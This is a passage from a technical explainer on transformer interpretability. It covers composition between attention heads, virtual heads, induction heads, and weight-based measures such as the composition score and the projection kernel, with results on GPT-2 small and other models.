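Let $h_1$ be a head in an earlier layer and $h_2$ a head in a later one. If $h_1$ gives all its attention to position $k$, it writes $W_{OV}^{h_1} x_k$ to the residual stream at the query position. This vector can affect $h_2$ in three ways.

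If $h_1$ wrote it at a source position of $h_2$, it enters a key. Its contribution to the attention score is

$$x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{h_2}\,\big(W_{OV}^{h_1} x_k\big) = x_i^T \big(W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\big)\, x_k$$

If $h_1$ wrote it at the destination, it enters the query. A single number equals its own transpose, so we can write this contribution in the same form:

$$\big(W_{OV}^{h_1} x_k\big)^T W_{QK}^{h_2}\, x_j = x_j^T \big((W_{QK}^{h_2})^T W_{OV}^{h_1}\big)\, x_k$$

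In the third connection, *V-composition*, $h_2$ uses the vector at a source position to compute a value. If $h_2$ attends to that position, it multiplies the vector by its own OV matrix and writes $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} x_k$.

| Composition | Where $h_1$ writes | Virtual weights | What changes in $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | at the destination of $h_2$ | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^T W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | where it attends |
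| K | at a source of $h_2$ | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | where it attends |
| V | at a source of $h_2$ | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | what it moves |

For a worked example, let $h_2$ be the head of width 1 from before. Its score is the destination's first coordinate times the source's second coordinate, and it writes twice the sum of the source's coordinates into the second coordinate. Let $h_1$ copy the first coordinate of its source into the second coordinate at its own position. The matrices are

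$$W_{OV}^{h_1} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{h_2} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h_2} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

and the three products are

$$Q: \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad K: \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad V: \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The Q product is zero because $h_1$ writes only to the second coordinate, while the queries of $h_2$ read only the first. Through the keys, $h_2$ can compare its destination with a token that $h_1$ attended to. Through the values, the two heads together copy the first coordinate of that token, multiplied by two.

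If the output of $h_1$ doubles under V-composition, the part of $h_2$'s output that comes from $h_1$ also doubles, as long as the attention pattern stays the same. Two successive moves of information amount to one move, so we can treat the two heads as one. With Q- or K-composition, doubling the output of $h_1$ changes the attention scores, and softmax then redistributes the attention over all source positions, so no fixed matrix can describe the effect on the output.

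The connections that matter depend on the task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* studies a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on six-token sequences to name the person who appears only once. Subtracting the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Doing the same for the values cut it by about 93%, and for the keys by about 27%. These figures add up to more than 100% because losing just one connection can make an answer wrong.

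### Expanding a two-layer model

Path expansion shows where these products appear in a whole model. With two attention layers and no MLP, the model is a product of four steps:

$$(I\otimes W_U)\Big(I + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(I\otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying this out gives

$$I\otimes W_UW_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^{h}\otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E\big) \;+\; \sum_{h_2}\sum_{h_1} \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)\otimes\big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big)$$

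The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. The second is a sum over the heads in both layers, and the third is a sum over the pairs of heads joined by V-composition. With twelve heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. Ferrando and colleagues point out that each path works like a shallow network.

The expansion takes the attention patterns as given, so Q- and K-composition do not appear in it. To find them, we have to expand the second layer's scores too. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$. After the first layer, the stream is

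$$x_i = e_i + \sum_h\sum_k A^h_{ik}\, W_{OV}^h\, e_k$$

Putting this into $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ for a second-layer head gives

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} ={}& e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j \\
&+ \sum_h\sum_k A^h_{ik}\; e_k^T (W_{OV}^h)^T W_{QK}\, e_j \\
&+ \sum_h\sum_k A^h_{jk}\; e_i^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^h\, e_k \\
&+ \sum_{h,h'}\sum_{k,l} A^h_{ik}A^{h'}_{jl}\; e_k^T (W_{OV}^h)^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h'}\, e_l
\end{aligned}$$

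The first line compares the tokens at the two positions, as in a one-layer model. In the second line, first-layer heads have moved information from other tokens to the destination, which is Q-composition. In the third, they have moved it to the source, which is K-composition. The last line combines the two. Counting heads but not positions, a score has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. Second-layer heads can use these terms to match on context as well as on the two tokens.

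*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) counts ten terms for a two-layer model when it treats all three forms of composition together. With one head per layer, the direct path and the first head contribute one term each, and the second head contributes eight, because its queries, keys and values can each come from the embedding or from the first head ($2^3 = 8$). Six of these eight involve the first head's output in a query or a key, so they affect the logits only through the softmax, not as separate amounts that add up to a logit.

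### Virtual attention heads

Each pair in the last sum of the logit expansion has the form of an ordinary head, with a pattern and an OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a *virtual attention head*. Its OV matrix is the product for V-composition, $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$, and its pattern is the product of the two patterns:

$$\big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ik} = \sum_j A^{h_2}_{ij}\,A^{h_1}_{jk}$$

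The virtual head's attention pattern combines the patterns of $h_1$ and $h_2$. If $h_2$ gives position 5 a weight of 0.8, and $h_1$ at position 5 gives position 2 a weight of 0.5, then the virtual head gives position 2 a weight of 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 through position 5. The full weight on position 2 is the sum of these products over all intermediate positions. The weights still sum to one, and the rank of the combined OV matrix is at most the head width.

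Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often found previous-token heads in their models but no heads that attended two tokens back, possibly because virtual heads already attended there. A head that attends to the subject of a clause could likewise combine with one that attends to the previous clause.

Virtual heads might also suit small tasks. An ordinary head has a whole attention pattern and, in GPT-2 small, 64 dimensions for what it copies, which is a lot of capacity for passing on whether a text is in the past or present tense. Virtual heads also far outnumber ordinary ones, so Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads would matter more in larger models.

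### How an induction head works

The best-understood example of composition is the *induction head*, which repeats what followed the current token earlier in the text. Given "A B … A", it raises the logit of B. For example, the name "Dursley" can split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared and the text now ends in "Mrs. Durs", an induction head can attend to the earlier "ley" and predict that "ley" comes next.

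A single attention layer cannot do this in general. The key at B contains information about B and its position, but nothing about the token before it, so a head cannot recognise B as the token that followed A. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that one layer is not enough, and looks for a small change to attention that would remove the restriction. In standard models, a head in an earlier layer first has to move information about A to B's position.

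Take the text "A B C A" and suppose that the stream has separate room for information about the current token and about the token before it:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends one position back. It writes information about A at the position of B, about B at the position of C, and so on. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that nearly every language model has some form of this behaviour.
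2. In the second layer, the induction head makes its query at the last position from the current token, A. It makes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. This is K-composition, and it produces a match at B.
3. The induction head attends to B. Its OV circuit reads the current token there and raises the logit of B.

If a match adds 5 to the score and everything else adds 0, the last position attends as follows:

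| Position | Current token | Token before | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

In the expanded score, all the work happens in the third line. A previous-token head has $A^h_{jk} \approx 1$ when $k = j-1$ and about 0 otherwise, so its K-composition term is close to

$$e_i^T\, W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

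This term must be large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. The rule does not depend on which tokens they are, so it also works for pairs that never appeared in training. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a marker at the start of the text and do nothing.

Q-composition is another solution. An earlier head at the second A could attend to the first A and copy its position. The later head could then use that position in its query to attend one position further on. *Induction heads—illustrated* explains that this needs position information in the stream, where an OV circuit can move it. GPT-2 adds position information to the stream, but the models in the 2021 paper do not. A model might be able to work out positions again, although *Induction heads—illustrated* says its author knew of no evidence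 that any model forms induction heads this way.

### Testing the explanation

Elhage and colleagues first tested the heads on random token sequences, each repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other would not help. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token.

They then tested this explanation on the weights. If it is right, the K-composition term should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should make each token raise its own logit. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, by the same reasoning as in the test for copying. When they plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive. They had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because a large product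 can have negative eigenvalues.

These tests support the mechanism without showing that it is the whole explanation. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a stricter experiment on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The researchers chose tokens after which induction is often useful and replaced the outputs of two induction heads with their outputs on unrelated text. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then restored only the inputs that the standard explanation requires: the token embeddings for queries and values, and the previous-token head's output for keys. This recovered 35% of the difference. A more detailed explanation did much better:

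| Explanation | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Detailed | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard explanation was weakest for the queries. Three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token and write a transformed version of it to the stream, where the induction heads' queries also read it. The detailed explanation includes these heads and lets queries and keys use the last three tokens instead of one. A match on several tokens is more reliable than a match on one. In a correction to their 2021 diagram, Elhage and colleagues also connected two of their induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens. So the induction heads use Q-composition as well as K-composition. V-composition plays a much smaller part, since token embeddings alone recovered 90% for the values.

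### Measuring all the virtual heads at once

Many virtual heads could still matter together even if each one has little effect. Elhage and colleagues cannot simply delete them, because a virtual head is a term in an equation and has no output of its own to set to zero. They found a way to measure all paths of a given length by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
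2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream instead. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Now the direct path and single heads reach the logits. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3. Each run adds paths with one more head.

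The difference in loss between successive runs is the marginal effect of the paths that the later run adds. To see why, suppose the stream is a single number, 1, at a single position. The first head writes twice what it reads, and the second writes three times what it reads. In the normal run, the stream goes from 1 to 3 and then to 12. Path expansion splits 12 into 1 for the direct path, 2 and 3 for the single heads, and 6 for the virtual head.

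| Run | Output added by head 1 | Output added by head 2 | Final stream | Outputs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 |
| Step 3 again | 2 | 9 | 12 | 2 and 9 |

In step 2, both heads read only the embedding, so the saved outputs are the single-head terms. In the next run, head 2 reads 1 + 2 = 3 and outputs 9, of which 6 comes from the virtual head. The last run adds that output to the stream.

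In their two-layer model, the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly, while single heads mattered much more, especially those in the second layer. But the frozen attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition. An induction head therefore counts as a single head here, although it depends on a previous-token head to determine where it attends. The small effect of the virtual heads shows only that V-composition was unimportant in this model.

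### How many paths does GPT-2 small have?

The number of paths grows quickly with depth. If we ignore the MLP layers, a path through GPT-2 small can skip each of the twelve attention layers or go through one of the twelve heads in that layer. A path through two heads uses two different layers, so there are 66 ways to choose the layers and 12 × 12 = 144 ways to choose the heads, which makes 9,504 paths. For three heads, there are 220 ways to choose the layers and $12^3 = 1{,}728$ ways to choose the heads, which makes 380,160 paths.

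| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| Any number | $13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$ |

A computer processing a million paths per second would need about nine months to process them all. Only one path in 60 million has three heads or fewer, while more than three quarters pass through 11 or 12 heads. These counts cover only the logits. A single attention score in the last layer, traced back to the embeddings on both the query and the key side, has $13^{22} \approx 3.2\times10^{24}$ terms. Each term depends on attention patterns in lower layers, which have expansions of their own.

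A researcher can examine a few hundred paths, so path-by-path analysis works only if a few short paths explain most of the behaviour. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because millions of tiny terms may add up to something large, and large terms may cancel. For a twelve-layer model, the rerunning method avoids the problem by sorting all the paths into 13 groups by length, which takes at most 14 runs. But it doesn't show which heads in a group matter.

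Another solution is to follow only the strongest paths. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start from a logit and work backwards, dividing the credit for it among earlier components. When they list individual paths, they drop any contribution below 0.001 and warn that this can miss weak routes in deeper models. They can still calculate the total credit for each input token without dropping anything, because they can add up the credit at each layer without listing the paths.

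### Composition in larger models

The circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small uses all three forms of composition. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads attend from the last token mainly to the second "John", yet write information about where the first "John" is. They get this information through V-composition with duplicate-token and induction heads, which have already written it at the second "John". Multiplying the attention pattern of an S-inhibition head by that of a duplicate-token head gives a virtual head that attends from the last token to the first "John".

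To find out what these heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. Replacing the S-inhibition heads' own outputs lowered the logit difference. Changing the position information had at least 88% of that effect, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%. The virtual heads therefore mostly carry the position of the first "John" rather than the name.

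The name movers use this pointer in their queries, so V-composition feeds into Q-composition. This takes at least three layers, so the two-layer model of 2021 could not do it. The rerunning method would also miss most of the effect in GPT-2 small, because freezing the name movers' patterns preserves the pointer's influence on those patterns. A small effect in that test would therefore not show that virtual heads are unimportant in a deep model.

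Chen and colleagues recovered the same connections from 100 ordinary prompts, without replacing any outputs. They ranked earlier heads by their credit in the queries, keys and values separately, leaving out the heads in the first layer:

| Later head and input | Earlier head | Median rank | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover, queries | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Name mover, keys | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |
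| S-inhibition, values | Duplicate token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition, values | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction, keys | Previous token | 3 | 98% |

The agreement is encouraging because the two methods work so differently. However, first-layer components received high credit even on prompts with three different names, where the task does not arise, and including them made some of the rankings worse. These results come from a single circuit, although Chen and colleagues also tested their method on a second one. The results show that particular virtual heads matter in GPT-2 small, but they don't measure how much all of its virtual heads contribute to its predictions.

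Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models during training. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than one layer, such heads formed early in training, at the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small attention-only models, removing the heads provided strong evidence that they cause most of this ability. They rated the evidence for this in large models as medium and correlational. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) also links induction heads in a variety of pretrained models to inferring hidden rules from prompts unlike the training data.

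*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers can match by meaning or sound. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query side contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key side contained a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so it differed only in its QK circuit.

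Luger and colleagues also traced a case of K-composition that does not involve induction. In a text about a trip to Zambia, an earlier head attended from the word "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and its OV circuit wrote features for Zambia at "a". A later head, which tends to attend between places that do not belong together, read those features into its key. It attended to "a" from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", with a weight of 0.87, although the two words were in unrelated phrases. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. This swap confirms what the later head responds to, while the evidence for the earlier head's role comes from its attention pattern and OV circuit.

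## Can connections between heads be read from the weights alone?

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair has three matrices of virtual weights, one for each kind of composition, and each matrix has 589,824 entries. Nobody can inspect them all, so researchers reduce each matrix to a single number that measures how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes. With these numbers, they can find parts of known circuits without running the model. But researchers disagree about how to calculate the numbers, and a high number does not show that the model uses the connection.

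### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the *composition score*. Let $W$ be the earlier head's writing matrix, $W_{OV}$. Let $R$ be the matrix through which the later head reads: $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition, and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms removes the overall size of the matrices and keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the pair of small heads in the previous section, the score is 1 for K-composition, 0 for Q-composition, and $2/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.707$ for V-composition.

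The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. Write the two matrices as

$$R = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad W = \sum_l s_l\, a_l b_l^T$$

The later head reads along the directions $v_k$, and the earlier head writes along the directions $a_l$. Their product is

$$RW = \sum_{k,l} \sigma_k\, s_l\,(v_k\cdot a_l)\; u_k b_l^T$$

The $u_k$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $b_l$, so the squared norm of the product is the sum of the squared coefficients. All the directions have length one, so $v_k\cdot a_l$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_{kl}$ between a reading direction and a writing direction. Dividing by the squared norms of $R$ and $W$ gives

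$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad q_l = \frac{s_l^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The weights $p_k q_l$ add up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high when the later head reads most strongly from the directions the earlier head writes most strongly. In the V-composition example, each head has a single direction and the two directions are 45° apart, so $C^2 = 0.5$.

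A score of 1 is possible only if each matrix has a single direction and the two directions coincide. Two heads that use the same 64 directions, all equally strong, score only $C^2 = 1/64$, because each writing direction matches one reading direction and is at right angles to the other 63. Scores between real heads are therefore small and hard to interpret without a baseline.

### What chance looks like

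Suppose we keep all the singular values but rotate the earlier head's writing directions at random. The squared cosines between one writing direction and a full set of $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, and after a random rotation no axis is favoured, so each averages $1/d$. A weighted average of such terms also averages $1/d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

For GPT-2 small, this is 1/768, or about 0.0013, which corresponds to a score of 0.036. The result does not depend on the singular values, so one baseline applies to every kind of component. In the two-dimensional example, chance is 1/2, so the V-composition score of 0.707 is what we should expect from unrelated directions.

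The singular values do affect how widely the squared score varies around this average. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives an exact formula for the variance. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, not the Wang of the study about Mary and John.) In the notation above, it becomes

$$\text{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_l q_l^2 - \frac1d\Big)$$

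The sums of squares are large when a few directions dominate, so $C^2$ varies more by chance for heads with a few strong directions. For two heads with 64 equally strong directions each, the standard deviation of $C^2$ in GPT-2 small is only about 2% of its mean.

### The bug in the 2021 diagram

Elhage and colleagues used the score to draw a diagram of their two-layer model, after subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shape. The diagram showed significant K-composition between one first-layer head, which attends to the previous token, and a few second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. No other composition seemed significant.

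They later found a bug in their own software library. Written out in full, the product for K-composition is $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, with the first two matrices from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. To save time, the library moved matrices from one end of the product to the other. This is valid for eigenvalues, as in the test for copying, but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, let

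$$A = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

All the eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are zero, but $AB$ is the zero matrix, while $BA = A$ has a norm of 1.

The library therefore calculated the norm of $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$ or $W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O$. Besides the intended link between the heads, $W_K W_O$, these products contain a second link, $W_V W_Q^T$, which measures whether the later head's queries read the same directions that the earlier head copies from. An induction head should have this link, because it compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head copied. So the faulty score highlighted induction heads and filtered out most other composition.

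The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere, mainly the link already mentioned between two induction heads and a second first-layer head. The bug affected only this diagram, where it made the model look simpler than it was.

### Finding narrow channels in GPT-2

The score was less useful in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads known from earlier experiments to interact did not reliably score higher than pairs with random heads. The paper also cites earlier work that found the score very noisy in models larger than toy ones.

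The formula for $C^2$ suggests why. Suppose two heads have 64 equally strong directions each and communicate through a single direction that they share exactly. That match adds only $1/64^2 \approx 0.00024$ to the squared score, less than a fifth of the chance level, so other overlaps between trained heads can easily hide it. If we keep only the piece of the earlier head's matrix that writes along this direction, the match adds $1/64$, twelve times the chance level.

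Merullo and colleagues did this for every piece of $W_{OV}$. In the S-inhibition head 8.6, piece 2 had the highest composition score with the queries of the name mover head 9.9, about five standard deviations above the average of the other 63 pieces. The duplicate-token head 3.0 had two outlier pieces, which scored highly with the values of the S-inhibition heads. The method found no outlier for K-composition between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5, possibly because an induction head has to compare whole token identities, which need many directions.

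To test the channels, they set the singular value of one piece to zero and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring piece of one S-inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, except in head 7.3. Keeping only the highest-scoring piece in every S-inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the piece with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04, so that piece did not carry the signal.

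The same directions also matter in another task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then a shuffled list with one object missing, and had it name the missing one. Using three pieces from the S-inhibition heads, they could steer head 9.9 towards an object based on its place in the first list. When they set the pieces to match the place of the correct answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. The intervention requires knowing where the answer is, so it shows what the channel controls but is not a way to improve the model.

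Without running the model, they could also recover much of the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John by starting from one piece of head 7.9 and looking for heads with high scores. But they had to know which piece to start from. A search for new connections was less conclusive. Piece 0 of head 8.3 scored highly with the name mover 9.9, and head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly continue the text, such as "pork" after "eating". Adding piece 0's writing direction to the stream changed what head 9.9 attended to in some texts but not in others.

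### Ignoring the strengths

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to directions with large singular values. They measure only how far the space that one head writes to overlaps with the space that another reads from. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the writing directions in $W_O$, and let the columns of $U'$ do the same for the reading directions in $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$. The *projection kernel* is

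$$PK = \|U^T U'\|_F^2$$

For heads of width 64, the overlap between two heads' subspaces ranges from 0 to 64. If the subspaces share exactly ten directions and their other directions are all at right angles, the overlap is 10. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream have an average overlap of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

The two measures can disagree completely. Take a stream four numbers wide and a head that writes along the first axis with strength 3 and along the second with strength 1. Reader A reads the first axis with strength 3 and the third with strength 1. Reader B reads the same two axes as the writer, but with strengths 1 and 3:

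| | Squared composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| Reader B | 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18 | 2 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 1 |

By the composition score, A is strongly connected to the writer and B is less connected than expected by chance. By the projection kernel, A is at chance and B has the highest possible value.

Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations of 0.89 for queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of this fall comes from the selection, because leaving out pairs that score low on both measures weakens any positive correlation. But researchers usually look only at the top pairs, so the choice of measure still determines which connections they find.

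Yamagiwa and colleagues tested which measure better picks out the heads involved in the task about Mary and John. They ranked pairs by each measure and checked whether the heads in the top pairs had a known role, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads counted as having a role, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. They also tried a simpler composition score that uses only $W_O$ and one reading matrix, as the projection kernel does, but keeps the singular values:

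| Model | Composition score | Simpler composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.395 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.141 | 0.224 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.251 |

The projection kernel does best in all three models. In BLOOM and Qwen, however, the simpler score achieves at least half of the projection kernel's improvement over the original score, so ignoring singular values can't explain all of that improvement. For values in GPT-2 small, two other similarity measures beat the projection kernel.

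The test also checks heads rather than connections, and some known connections are missing even from the 30 highest-scoring pairs for each kind of composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that other pairs may score highly because they belong to circuits for other tasks.

Their diagram did lead to a new observation about head 4.7 in GPT-2 small. Many earlier heads write in directions that its values read, and many later heads read the directions it writes in. They guessed that it attends mainly to its own position and passes information on, and its attention patterns confirmed the first part. Later heads could also get this information directly from the stream, so it is unclear what head 4.7 adds.

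### A map of every connection

Wang later calculated the composition score for all pairs of components in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. The components include heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding, which form 633 million pairs in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B. Wang calculated the scores from products only as wide as a head, because multiplying out the full matrices would have been too slow. On one consumer graphics card, this took 15 seconds for the smallest model and 11 minutes for the largest.

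Wang compared the squared score of each pair with the mean and standard deviation under random rotation. The table gives the percentage of head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the percentage at least two below:

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
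| Pythia-160M after 1,000 steps | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160M, fully trained | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B, fully trained | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Training therefore first aligns many heads and later moves others apart. In all seven models, more pairs of heads score below chance than above it for V-composition, and Wang leaves the reason open. This is consistent with the weak V-composition in the two-layer model of 2021. V-composition may still be important, because a low average over all 64 directions can hide a channel that uses only a few of them. The duplicate-token head 3.0, for example, passes its signal through just two.

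A pair can also be many standard deviations from chance without being strongly connected. Among the GPT-2 small pairs above chance for K-composition, the median is 16 standard deviations above it. For the idealised heads with 64 equally strong directions, that would make the squared score only about a third higher than chance. In real heads the directions differ in strength, which makes the standard deviation larger, so 16 standard deviations is a bigger difference.

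Nearly half of all pairs score above chance, so Wang needed a stricter test to draw a useful diagram. The test compares each pair with other pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, and keeps only those with exceptionally high scores. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small. These connections often span long distances, with the test linking 6% of head pairs in neighbouring layers but 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart.

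A standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks then sorted the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads and two of the three name movers. The previous-token head 4.11 had the highest K-composition score with each of these induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no single outlying direction for this connection. Together, these results suggest that the whole-matrix score works better for broad channels than for narrow ones.

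### Removing a community

To find out whether the 30 heads work together, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. In GPT-2 small, the average loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first half to 0.21 on the copy. Wang calls this difference of 12.40 nats the *induction gain*. The next step was to replace the heads' outputs with their averages and compare the effect with that of random sets of heads from the same layers:

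| Heads removed | Number | Induction gain lost | Random sets (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| All but the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Removing head 4.11 or the other 24 heads alone has a small effect, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9% of the gain, which suggests that they can stand in for each other. Wang also takes the difference between 60.8% and 94.7% as evidence of backup heads that the usual search for induction heads misses. But some of the 25 heads probably supply information to the induction heads rather than back them up, in which case removing either the 25 heads or the induction heads would break the same mechanism. That would explain why the effects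 of removing each group add up to more than 100%.

Similar experiments on five other models also destroyed most of the gain, but not all of them are good evidence. In GPT-2 medium, removing 47 heads destroyed 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for random sets. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1%, almost as much as removing the community. The community in Pythia-2.8B contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so random sets from the same layers had to include many of the same heads. Random sets from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, but they were not spread over the layers in the same way. Wang did not test the other communities in GPT-2 small, so it is unknown whether they have a function.

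### Wires between neurons

A neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so the composition score between two neurons is the absolute cosine between one's write direction and the other's read direction. About 14 of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small would be expected to score at least 0.2 by chance, but Wang found 140,927. Wang also found 2,066 pairs that scored at least 0.5, where none would be expected by chance, and calls these pairs *wires*. Most pairs still score close to chance, so strong direct connections are rare, but there are far too many to be accidental.

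On ordinary text, the activations of pairs of wired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This shows that the two neurons tend to be active together, or that one tends to be active when the other is not. It doesn't show that the first causes the second to respond, since both could respond to the same thing in the text.

Wang also ranked neurons by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced GPT-2 small's induction gain by less than 1%, but removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.11 nats. So the ranking finds neurons that matter for induction, but their effect is spread over hundreds of them.

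### Two directions that induction depends on

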